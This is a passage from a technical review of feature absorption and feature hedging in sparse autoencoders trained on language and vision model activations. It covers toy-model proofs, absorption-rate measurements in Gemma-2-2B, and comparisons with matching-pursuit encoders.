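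They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was also present, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latents for features 2 and 3 were still perfect. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction but was now active only when feature 0 occurred without feature 1, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained feature 0. The latent for feature 1 was active on the right inputs, but its decoder direction had become the sum of features 0 and 1.

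The two runs used perpendicular features and differed only in which features occurred together, so the true directions did not cause the absorption. The learned directions became correlated, however, because the SAE had learned the atoms p and d described in the "animal" and "dog" example.

### Why the loss rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. As before, p is the parent's direction and q is the perpendicular part that the child adds. The possible inputs are p, p + q and 0. The proof considers SAEs with two ReLU latents, no biases, and weights that depend on a number δ between 0 and 1.

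| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δq | p |
| Child | q | q + δp |

At δ = 0 there is no absorption, and at δ = 1 it is complete.

On the input p, the activations are

parent: ⟨p − δq, p⟩ = 1  and  child: ⟨q, p⟩ = 0

so the output is p. On the input p + q, they are

parent: ⟨p − δq, p + q⟩ = 1 − δ  and  child: ⟨q, p + q⟩ = 1

and the output is

(1 − δ)p + (q + δp) = p + q

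On the input 0, both activations and the output are zero, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ and the reconstruction error can't influence the choice of δ.

The sparsity penalty can. The activations add up to 1 on the input p and to 2 − δ on p + q. If these inputs have probabilities P₁₀ and P₁₁, the expected sum is

P₁₀ + (2 − δ)P₁₁

Its derivative with respect to δ is −P₁₁, so as long as the child ever occurs, the loss falls as absorption increases and is lowest at δ = 1. With the toy model's frequencies, P₁₀ = 0.20 and P₁₁ = 0.05, the expected sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

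One might suspect that part of this saving is an artefact. The child's decoder direction grows from length 1 to √2, and a latent with a longer decoder direction needs less activation to produce the same output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, closed this loophole when they trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. With that correction, the cost of p + q is

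1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which still falls throughout, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Absorption still pays, but it saves 0.59 per input instead of 1.

The proof compares only SAEs of this one form, so it doesn't show that training will reach δ = 1. The evidence for that comes from the trained toy models. The proof also relies on the hierarchy, in which q occurs only with p. If q occurred alone, the child latent would output q + δp, with a squared error of δ². For small δ, this error is smaller than the saving in sparsity, which is proportional to δ, so a little absorption would still lower the loss.

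Chanin and colleagues found such partial absorption when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances. When both features were present, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1. They also found it under a strict hierarchy when feature 0's magnitude varied. Whenever the child latent was active, it supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent supplied the rest. The parent latent's activation was 0.22 when the parent's true magnitude was 1, 0.12 when it was 0.9, and zero when it was 0.75.

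Absorption can occur without a penalty on the sum of activations. Chanin and colleagues trained a batch TopK SAE, which has no such penalty but limits the average number of active latents, in this case to two per input. The data had twelve features, and an average input contained 2.14 of them, slightly over the limit. The SAE learned absorption, which brings the average number of active latents down to 1.90 by keeping the parent latent inactive whenever the child feature is present.

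### The word "short"

Absorption is harder to show in a language model because nobody knows the model's true features. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the new word, then looked for latents that matched each probe.

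In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S" and detected S words with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", activated instead.

The cosine between latent 1085's decoder direction and the "starts with S" probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

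Chanin and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the model used this contribution. In the first, they set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the difference between the correct letter's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) and the average logit of the other 25 letters. Removing latent 1085 changed the difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

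Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", which could have caused the effect. The second ablation therefore repeated the test after removing the component along the probe direction from the latent's decoder direction. Setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the information that "short" starts with S had been passing through this small component.

As with the "animal" atom, reading the texts on which latent 6510 is active would not reveal the S words it misses. Finding them requires going through a list of S words and checking whether the latent is active on each one.

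### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a measurement. For each letter and each SAE, it works as follows.

1. Use the k-sparse probe test to find the main latents for the letter, including any splits.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each latent.
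4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

If a letter has more than 200 missed tokens, they estimate the count from a random sample of 200.

The cosine threshold of 0.025 is very weak on its own. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so roughly one random latent in nine would exceed the threshold. Chanin and colleagues use it only to filter latents before running the ablations, which are slow. Most absorbing latents had cosines between 0.05 and 0.15. The margin of 1.0 is the stricter requirement, and they report that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 should work as well.

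Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. Changing the sparsity didn't produce a perfect detector. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. None matched the linear probe's F1.

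The absorption measurement stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the answer will appear. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect that absorption continues in later layers, but this method can't detect it.

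They also consider the rate an underestimate in the layers it does cover. It excludes cases where several latents absorb the feature together, because no single latent then leads the next by the required 1.0. It also excludes partial absorption, because a token is not counted if the main latent activates even weakly.

An alternative they propose replaces the ablation with arithmetic. If latent l has activation zₗ and decoder direction dₗ, and v is the probe direction, then the latent's share of the letter's direction in the activation x is

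zₗ⟨dₗ, v⟩ / ⟨x, v⟩

SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE tests, uses a version of this test with a minimum share of 40% and the same cosine threshold of 0.025. This version works at every layer and is much faster, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies these thresholds to SAEs trained on GPT-2 and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

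It is less clear how much these scores vary from run to run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that most of SAEBench's general quality scores are noisier than researchers had assumed. The audit left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring overall quality.

### Measurements from 2026

Zhang and colleagues applied the 40% rule to 36 SAEs from SAEBench, all trained on Gemma-2-2B. Absorption was again highest in wide, sparse SAEs. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the average absorption rate over the 26 letters was 22–32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. In every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, that average was at most 2.4%.

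The absorption rate of ReLU SAEs never exceeded 7.8%, but this low rate can be misleading. In those with an L0 below about 50, the latents closest to a letter were active on only 9–70% of its tokens, and usually no other latent represented the letter on the rest. These SAEs had no latent that reliably detected the letter, so there was little for other latents to absorb.

Low absorption at a high L0 also has a cost, as the figures for the TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents show.

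| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, all letters pooled | 41% | 3% | 0% |
| Chance that the parent latent is active when a child latent is | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Precision of the parent latent | 80% | 42% | 16% |
| Letters for which the parent latent covers at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 640, absorption disappears because the parent latent is active almost every time a child latent is. But the parent latent is also active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so its activity is weak evidence for any one of them.

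Zhang and colleagues also question whether absorbing latents are children of the latents they replace. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 S tokens in the test set. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and one of them absorbed 306. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S.

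Across all the SAEs, they found 7,067 absorbing latents, and none was active only on tokens where the parent latent was active. This is partly true by definition, since an absorbing latent is active where the parent latent is silent. About half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't start with the letter, which is better evidence that a child can be absorbed without always appearing with its parent. In the toy model, a child that appears without its parent makes absorption less favorable, and 5% of such cases were enough to make it partial. Trained SAEs evidently absorb features even when the child appears without its parent much more often. Zhang and colleagues describe absorption as an overlap between two concepts, where the SAE uses the more specific one on the tokens they share.

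Absorption is usually spread over many latents. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Many of these latents stood for a single word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem".

A latent in a TopK SAE is inactive if its score is zero or negative, or if its score is positive but not among the k largest, which the SAE keeps. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens on which a child latent was active and the parent was not. At k = 20, the parent's score was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, so the parent was usually inactive because other latents scored higher. In the proof, by contrast, a negative weight on q makes the parent inactive. In most of the SAEs, the parent also ranked far below the top k. At k of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900,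 so a slightly larger k would rarely have made it active.

A latent can fail to fire for reasons other than absorption, so measuring absorption requires checking which other latents fired in its place. The main latents for B and M missed many Indonesian verbs with the prefixes *ber-* and *meN-*. Among the missed verbs that the probe classified correctly, other latents absorbed only 1 of 84 for B and 6 of 243 for M. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to the language model, which represents the first letter of such words only weakly. Across whole SAEs, the absorption rate had almost no correlation with the overall rate of missed tokens (0.15), but it had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of missed tokens on which another latent associated with the letter was active.

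All these measurements treat absorption as all-or-nothing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) also look for a "soft" form, in which the parent's activation gradually falls as the child's rises, like the parent's coefficient of 1 − ε in the "animal" and "dog" example. On inputs where at least one child is active, they compute the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child. A low or negative correlation suggests soft absorption. In SAEs trained on visual data, they found that both forms systematically damaged the hierarchy among latents.

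The word "absorption" also has an almost opposite use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to cases where a parent direction replaces its children, such as one "fruit" latent in place of "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose that k children are active, that each adds a part with squared length α² which the parent doesn't cover, and that every active latent costs λ. Coding the children separately costs kλ. Using only the parent costs λ plus an error of kα². The parent is cheaper when

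λ > α²k/(k − 1)

This formula predicted the transition point to within 15% in all 30 synthetic tests. It describes a loss of detail, whereas in the "short" case the SAE keeps the detail but the general latent does not activate.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires enough latents to represent both the parent and the child. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when an SAE has too few. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, p and q. The parent p was present in 25% of inputs. The child q was present in a fifth of those inputs and no others. Ideally, the latent would represent only p, but its direction also contained about a quarter as much q as p. They call this mixing feature hedging.

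The mixture lowers the reconstruction error. If the encoder and decoder share one direction l of length 1 and there are no biases, the squared error on an input x is ‖x‖² − ⟨l, x⟩² when ⟨l, x⟩ ≥ 0. Training therefore maximizes the average of ⟨l, x⟩². For these inputs, the best l contains 0.24 times as much q as p, which agrees with the trained SAE. Compared with l = p, this direction gives a slightly worse reconstruction when p occurs alone and a much better one when q is also present, reducing the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038.

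A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the latent has to be active whenever p is present, and adding some of q to its direction never makes it active on any other input.

Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When q could occur without p but was twice as likely to occur with it, the latent still mixed in some of q under a weak sparsity penalty, but not a strong one. When q was half as likely to occur with p as without it, the latent mixed in a negative amount of q, whatever the penalty. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered p and q perfectly, so the correlation was harmful only when the SAE lacked a latent for one of them.

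| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relationship between the features | One nearly always implies the other | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Effect on the parent latent | Encoder changes, decoder stays correct | Encoder and decoder both take on the other feature |
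| Gets worse as the SAE becomes | Wider | Narrower |

Chanin and colleagues used this difference in the decoder to look for hedging in language models. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training. As a control, they also trained the original SAE for longer on the same data. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts of their directions that the new latents represent. The hedging degree measures how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the movement expected for 64 random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because it doesn't change the parent's decoder direction.

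A single latent added to one SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used for these and other kinds of links, so the two latents are close to a parent and child.

On the same model, the hedging degree was highest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the width increased but remained above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest width tested. Absorption increases with width, so choosing a narrower SAE to avoid it increases hedging.

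## Are greedy selection errors and feature absorption the same failure?

In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the true directions were perpendicular, so matching pursuit (MP) with the true dictionary would have recovered every input correctly. The SAE trained on the same data still absorbed the parent feature. Absorption therefore needs features that occur together and a training loss that rewards sparsity, but not correlated directions.

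Greedy selection errors need correlated directions. Given the input e₁ + e₂, matching pursuit picks c because c overlaps both atoms, no matter how rarely the two features occur together.

The table compares the four failures described so far. An "exact solver" finds the sparsest code for a given error, however long that takes.

| | Wrong first atom | Component spread over several atoms | Splitting | Absorption |
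|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Fixed | Fixed | Learned | Learned |
| Main cause | Correlated directions | Correlated directions, or no atom for the component | Spare latents and a reward for sparsity | Co-occurring features and a reward for sparsity |
| Would an exact solver avoid it? | Yes, if no other code is as sparse as the true one | Yes, unless the component has no atom | No | No, once the child's atom contains the parent |
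| What it affects | Individual inputs | Individual inputs | All inputs with the general feature | A whole class of inputs, such as all texts about dogs |
| Effect on reconstruction | Larger error for the same number of atoms | Error falls more slowly, or stalls | Error usually falls | None in the toy model |

The two failures can still occur together. Absorption replaces the perpendicular atoms p and q with p and d = (p + q)/√2, which overlap by 0.71. This overlap can lead a greedy method to favour d.

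For example, the parent is fully present in the input p + 0.6q. With p and q as atoms, the parent's coefficient is 1. With p and d, the exact code gives the parent only 0.4, and two steps of MP give it 0.2. The learned dictionary therefore lowers the coefficient by 0.6, and greedy selection lowers it by a further 0.2. During training, each such choice can also make the next one more likely, because the reconstruction error on an input changes only the decoder directions of the latents active on it.

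### Scoring every atom against the original input

Most SAEs select atoms all at once rather than one at a time. For example, a TopK SAE with tied weights (the encoder is the transpose of the decoder) and zero biases scores every atom against the original input and uses the k largest scores as coefficients.

On e₁ + e₂, the scores of e₁, e₂ and c are 1, 1 and 1.2. With k = 2, the SAE keeps c and one true atom, say e₁. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) would keep the same pair, but the SAE's one-shot coefficients are much worse. Its output, 1.2c + e₁, has a squared error of 1, compared with 0.56 for 1.2c alone. Adding the true atom increases the error because 1.2c already contains 0.72e₁, and the SAE adds a full e₁ to that. Matching pursuit (MP) would add only the missing 0.28e₁.

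One-shot selection also fails on some inputs that MP handles correctly. On 2e₁ + e₂, the directions e₁, e₂ and c score 2, 1 and 1.8, so the SAE keeps e₁ and c and misses e₂. MP picks e₁ first and subtracts 2e₁, which leaves e₂. On this residual, e₂ scores 1 and c scores only 0.6, so MP picks e₂ next.

One-shot selection can hide absorption in a dictionary by keeping the parent latent active. On the dog text p + q, p scores 1 and d scores 1.41, so with k = 2 the SAE keeps both. The "animal" latent is correctly active, but the output is 2p + q, which contains the parent twice and has a squared error of 1. Training can remove this error by changing the child's atom from d back to q. It can also change the encoder so that the parent latent stays inactive on dog texts, as in Chanin and colleagues' absorption proof, where the parent's encoder direction becomes p − q. A TopK SAE can leave the parent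 out without this encoder change if k is 1 or if enough other latents score higher.

### What a separately trained encoder can correct

An encoder with its own weights can solve the three-atom example completely. For an input (x₁, x₂, x₃), let the scores be

e₁: x₁ − 1.134x₃
e₂: x₂ − 1.134x₃
c: 1.890x₃

On e₁ + e₂ the scores are 1, 1 and 0, which is the correct code. Each encoder direction is perpendicular to the other two atoms, so their contributions don't affect its score. Such directions exist whenever the atoms are linearly independent, but they amplify some noise. On (1, 1, 0.1) the scores are 0.89, 0.89 and 0.19, the same coefficients OMP gave after refitting.

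This solution fails if the dictionary also contains e₃ = (0, 0, 1). Suppose that any one or two of the four atoms can be active, with any positive coefficients. When e₁ is active alone, c's score can be zero or negative, because the ReLU outputs zero either way. But when e₁ and c are both active, c's score must equal c's coefficient, so e₁ must contribute exactly zero. The same argument applies to e₂ and e₃. Since c is 0.6e₁ + 0.6e₂ + 0.529e₃, a linear score that is zero on those three atoms is also zero on c, so no encoder direction for c can work. A bias doesn't help, because the score has to be proportional to c's coefficient.

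The amortisation gap theorem of O'Neill and colleagues extends this argument to every dictionary with more atoms (n) than dimensions (m). The encoder's scores for the n inputs that each contain a single feature form an n × n matrix. Comparing these inputs with inputs that contain two features shows that every off-diagonal entry must be zero, so the matrix has rank n. But the scores are linear functions of an m-dimensional input, so the rank can't exceed m.

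The theorem rules out one encoder producing exact codes for all allowed combinations, but it doesn't apply to encoders with several layers. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with older proofs that a ReLU encoder close to the true dictionary recovers most randomly drawn codes.

Their synthetic data had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. They trained the encoders directly on the true codes, so no dictionary had to be learned. They then paired each latent with a true feature and scored each method by the average correlation between the paired values, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). A perfect score is 1. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time.

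### Keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder

An encoder-swap test can show whether absorption comes from the encoder or the decoder. A researcher keeps a trained SAE's decoder but computes new codes with a stronger solver, using inputs where a general latent fails to activate when it should. If the latent still doesn't activate, another latent's atom probably includes the general latent's direction.

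A stronger solver would not bring the parent back on the dog text, because √2d is the only exact code over p and d. The same would probably be true for the word "short", because its own latent already supplies the usual amount of the "starts with S" direction, leaving little for the main S latent to add. A stronger solver can also turn off a parent that the original encoder kept active. With the tied TopK encoder and k = 2, the "animal" latent was active on the dog text, but an exact solver would turn it off.

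The solver's settings affect the answer. If the solver is allowed more active atoms than the encoder was, it might bring back the parent just to reduce a small remaining error. If negative coefficients are allowed, it could use combinations that a ReLU SAE can't produce.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) includes an early version of the swap in an appendix, which compares Gated and standard decoders using gradient pursuit in place of their encoders. A Gated SAE uses one computation to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. Gradient pursuit is a variant of OMP that approximates the refit with matrix multiplications, and here it was restricted to non-negative coefficients. An exact solution would have been intractable because the decoders routinely have hundreds of thousands of atoms.

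Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured loss recovered, the share of a language model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Gradient pursuit did better than the encoders of both standard and Gated SAEs, but the improvement was smaller for the Gated SAE. Part of the Gated SAE's advantage came from its decoder, which did slightly better than the standard one at most sparsity levels.

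Surprisingly, standard decoders trained with an L0 of about 100 did better than those trained with an L0 of about 10, even when gradient pursuit could use only about ten atoms. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that this may partly be an artefact, because standard SAEs have many weakly active latents that inflate their L0.

Loss recovered can't show whether a missing parent latent has become active again. The code √2d reconstructs the dog text perfectly, so it would score 100% even with the "animal" latent inactive.

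O'Neill and colleagues ran the swap on synthetic data, where they could check the codes directly. When they supplied the true dictionary, optimising the coefficients separately for each input gave the highest MCC of all the methods they compared. But when the SAE had to learn its dictionary, this optimisation reached about the same MCC as the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which optimises the codes during training as well, scored over 10% higher than either.

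Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this at larger scales. They generated data with 50 to 10,000 concepts, usually ten active at a time, and trained several SAE designs. Their solver, FISTA, minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients. It updates all the coefficients together, so unlike OMP it can drop an atom that it used earlier. They compared four ways of obtaining codes:

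- the SAE's own encoder;
- FISTA on the frozen SAE dictionary, starting from zero or from the encoder's codes;
- FISTA on a dictionary learned by sparse coding, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the atoms;
- FISTA on the true dictionary.

With the SAE dictionaries, the MCC was about 0.15 to 0.4 whether the codes came from the encoder or from FISTA. The SAE atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions. The MCC was about 0.75 to 0.95 with the dictionary learned by sparse coding, and at least 0.95 with the true dictionary. Varying FISTA's penalty over three orders of magnitude made at most a modest difference.

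In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments with 100 concepts, the encoder apparently caused most of the error in TopK SAEs, although they conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. TopK learned a good dictionary, whose atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions. FISTA on that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87, even on combinations of concepts that never appeared in training. The TopK encoder reached only 0.35 to 0.45 in a separate experiment of the same size, and only about half of the latents it activated were correct.

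Some of the other SAEs were also poor examples of sparse coding, since the ReLU and JumpReLU designs in the smaller experiments kept about 90% of their latents active when only a tenth of the concepts were present. Their bad dictionaries may therefore result from too weak a sparsity penalty, which is almost the opposite of what causes absorption.

With 5,000 concepts, neither method found the right directions, and with 10,000 the MCC of sparse coding fell to about 0.3. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on codes from sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for TopK codes and 95.6% for the raw activations. This comparison changes both the dictionary and the solver, so it can't show which one caused the difference in accuracy.

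None of these experiments measured absorption. O'Neill and colleagues used uncorrelated features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues used data without parent and child features. Their results show that SAE training can produce a dictionary that better inference won't repair. The algebra of p and d, not these experiments, shows that an absorbing dictionary has this problem.

### Is absorption a valid sparse code?

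An absorbing dictionary might be a correct description at another level of detail. Every dog is an animal, so an active "dog" latent already implies "animal", and listing both is redundant and doesn't improve the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly.

Recent theory supports part of this view. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, treat an SAE as a code with three costs. Rate is the average number of active latents, distortion is the mean squared error, and polysemanticity measures how far each atom is from a single true concept. They assume perpendicular concepts that are either present or absent, no biases, and atoms that are sums of whole concepts. If every atom stands for exactly one concept,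 then

rate + distortion = average number of concepts present

Leaving a concept out of the dictionary saves one active latent whenever the concept occurs but adds a squared error of 1, so the sum of active latents and squared error stays the same. For the parent and child in Chanin and colleagues' toy model, this sum averages 0.30 for every dictionary of single-concept atoms. The absorbing dictionary averages only 0.25, because it has no error and an average of 0.25 active latents. Chanin and colleagues conclude that such mixed atoms are an optimal response to the data rather than a failure of the optimiser.

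They also work out when a mixed atom is worth having if there are three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents. Compare a dictionary with atoms for B and C to one with atoms for A + B and C, and let both latents be active at once. The mixed dictionary has the lower error exactly when

P(A and B) > P(B without A)

If B is a child of A, the right-hand side is zero, so the mixed atom always wins this comparison. Against a dictionary with atoms for A and C, it wins only if A occurs more often with B than without it. It doesn't win in the toy model, where A occurs with B 5% of the time and without B 20% of the time.

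Mencattini and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation. Suppose all three concepts are independent and each is present in 60% of inputs. A and B then occur together in 36% of inputs, and B occurs without A in 24%, so the mixed atom wins even though the correlation is zero. This disagrees with Chanin and colleagues' account of feature hedging. The two accounts are closer for rare features, because if A and B are both rare, A can be present in more than half of the inputs containing B only if the two are strongly correlated.

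The restriction to whole concepts also matters because it excludes mixtures that an SAE can learn. Chanin and colleagues' single-latent SAE learned an atom with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studies dictionaries that minimise squared error plus a penalty on the sum of non-negative coefficients, which are computed by a perfect solver instead of an encoder. Without assuming anything about how the data arose, Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is, unless their atoms are identical.

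A short calculation shows why. Let the parent's atom a and the child's atom b overlap by ρ, and let z be the child's coefficient. Replace b with b + δa for a small δ, and lower the parent's coefficient by δz. The output stays the same. If the penalty counts each coefficient times the length of its atom, the parent's cost falls by δz and the child's rises by about ρδz. The total changes by

−δz(1 − ρ)

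which is negative unless ρ = 1. So the loss can always be improved, as long as the parent is active whenever the child is. The improvement stops when the parent's coefficient reaches zero on those inputs, and that is absorption. This extends Chanin and colleagues' result from perpendicular features to features at any angle. Even a perfect solver during training would therefore not prevent absorption under this loss.

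In Dorrell's account, splitting and absorption both produce a stable dictionary by making latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with one latent for each breed, while absorption gives some breeds their own latents and keeps "dog" for the rest.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. This is limited evidence, because a pair normally passes if the child is active even once without the parent. The same SAE violated the condition on other data. A latent for French loan words, rare in the mostly English training text, was active on much of French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. Latents that are mutually exclusive in the training data can therefore become parent and child on other data.

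These theories establish that absorption is a good solution to the training problem, but not that the resulting latents match a level of detail in the language model. Dorrell shows that, under the same loss, adding latents keeps improving the code until there is roughly one for every direction containing a data point. For example, a French legal text coded as e₁ + e₂ has a penalty of 2, but a dedicated atom for French legal texts lowers it to 1.41. With enough latents, neither "French" nor "legal text" would activate on it. Shi and colleagues describe a case where even a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two. The latents' level of detail therefore depends on how many the researcher chose.

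Absorption also mixes levels of detail within one dictionary. A clean split of "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry" produces latents with simple meanings, whereas absorption can produce a latent for words that start with S except "short" and any other words that have their own latents. One can recover the general feature by summing the active latents' contributions along its direction, but only if one already knows that direction.

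Work on images gives evidence that SAE fragments aren't the only description available. Mencattini and colleagues studied fragmented visual concepts in DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into a grid of patches. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches wouldn't change its loss. If a "grass" latent misses patches in the middle of a lawn, the loss doesn't penalize the gaps.

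Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, predicts part of each patch's code from the neighbouring patches and uses a second set of latents for local detail. Its training loss penalises differences in the predicted part between neighbouring patches. With TopK, the best latent for an object class reached 65.4% of a linear probe's F1 score, compared with 57.5% for an ordinary SAE. Reconstruction was worse, mainly in fine spatial detail, with the share of variance explained falling below the ordinary SAE's by 0.11 at low spatial frequencies and 0.37 at high ones.

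This trade-off fits the theory that mixed or partial atoms can improve reconstruction. However, on synthetic data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE with JumpReLU had a higher F1 for detecting active concepts and better reconstruction in all 300 settings tested. The fragments that the ordinary JumpReLU SAE learned on this data were not an efficient code at any level of detail. These gaps aren't necessarily absorption, since the latents that fill them don't have to represent more specific concepts.

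For language models, the most direct evidence is the ablation that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short". When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the absorbing latent, the latent's effect on spelling disappeared. Removing it shouldn't have mattered if the model treated "short" as a separate unit with no general "starts with S" feature. The model was using the same direction for "short" as for other S words, although the S latent did not activate. Shi and colleagues note that this establishes absorption for one latent in one dictionary.

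## Does a matching pursuit encoder avoid absorption in practice?

An MP-SAE encodes an activation by running a fixed or capped number of matching pursuit steps on its own decoder directions, so it has no separate encoder. Training adjusts those directions to reduce the remaining squared error. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because each step activates at most one new latent.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* gives two reasons to expect this design to suit hierarchies. First, after the encoder picks a general atom, it chooses the next atom to match what the general one left unexplained. Specific atoms should therefore come to represent only what they add, which favours conditional orthogonality. In the "animal" and "dog" example, training should produce q and not d. Second, the encoder can find features that no single linear readout can. Each step takes inner products with the residual, which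 depends on all the earlier picks, so later coefficients aren't linear functions of the input.

### A synthetic tree

Costa and colleagues first tested the idea on 20 known directions arranged in two levels. Eleven were parents, and three of the parents had three children each. Directions on different levels were perpendicular, while siblings could overlap. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs alongside the MP-SAE, all with fixed L0 targets. (A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input from nested subsets of its latents, which pushes general features into the smallest subset.)

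When siblings overlapped only a little, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs reproduced those overlaps but showed absorption, with their atoms for the children taking on the parents' directions. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but made siblings point partly away from each other. Only the MP-SAE both kept parents and children apart and reproduced the overlaps between siblings.

Costa and colleagues then increased the overlap between siblings and measured two errors in each learned dictionary, taking the median of ten runs. The first error is how far the overlaps within a level are from the true ones. The second is the overlap between levels, which should be zero. The MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure at low and moderate overlap. At high overlap both errors rose, and eventually the MP-SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the siblings.

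So an MP-SAE can learn difference atoms from data on which ordinary SAEs learn whole-concept atoms. But the conditions were favourable, with only 20 concepts and data that satisfied conditional orthogonality exactly. Both errors also describe the learned atoms, not which latents are active on which inputs. *Tree SAE* also points out that the MP-SAE doesn't identify which latents are parents and children of each other.

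### Vision models and handwritten digits

In their experiments on trained networks, Costa and colleagues mostly used vision and vision-language models, and reported only preliminary results on language models. They trained SAEs with 25 times as many latents as dimensions on the final layers of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer. On all four, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other designs at the same sparsity. They take this as indirect evidence that it recovers features that ordinary SAEs miss. But absorption also improves reconstruction at a given sparsity, so the improvement could come from either recovering those features or absorption.

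Costa and colleagues also measured cumulative coherence. As with the handwritten digits in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the MP-SAE's dictionary was more coherent than those of the standard SAEs, but the atoms it used together on one input were less coherent. They interpret this as conditional orthogonality, since the encoder selects well-separated atoms from an overlapping dictionary.

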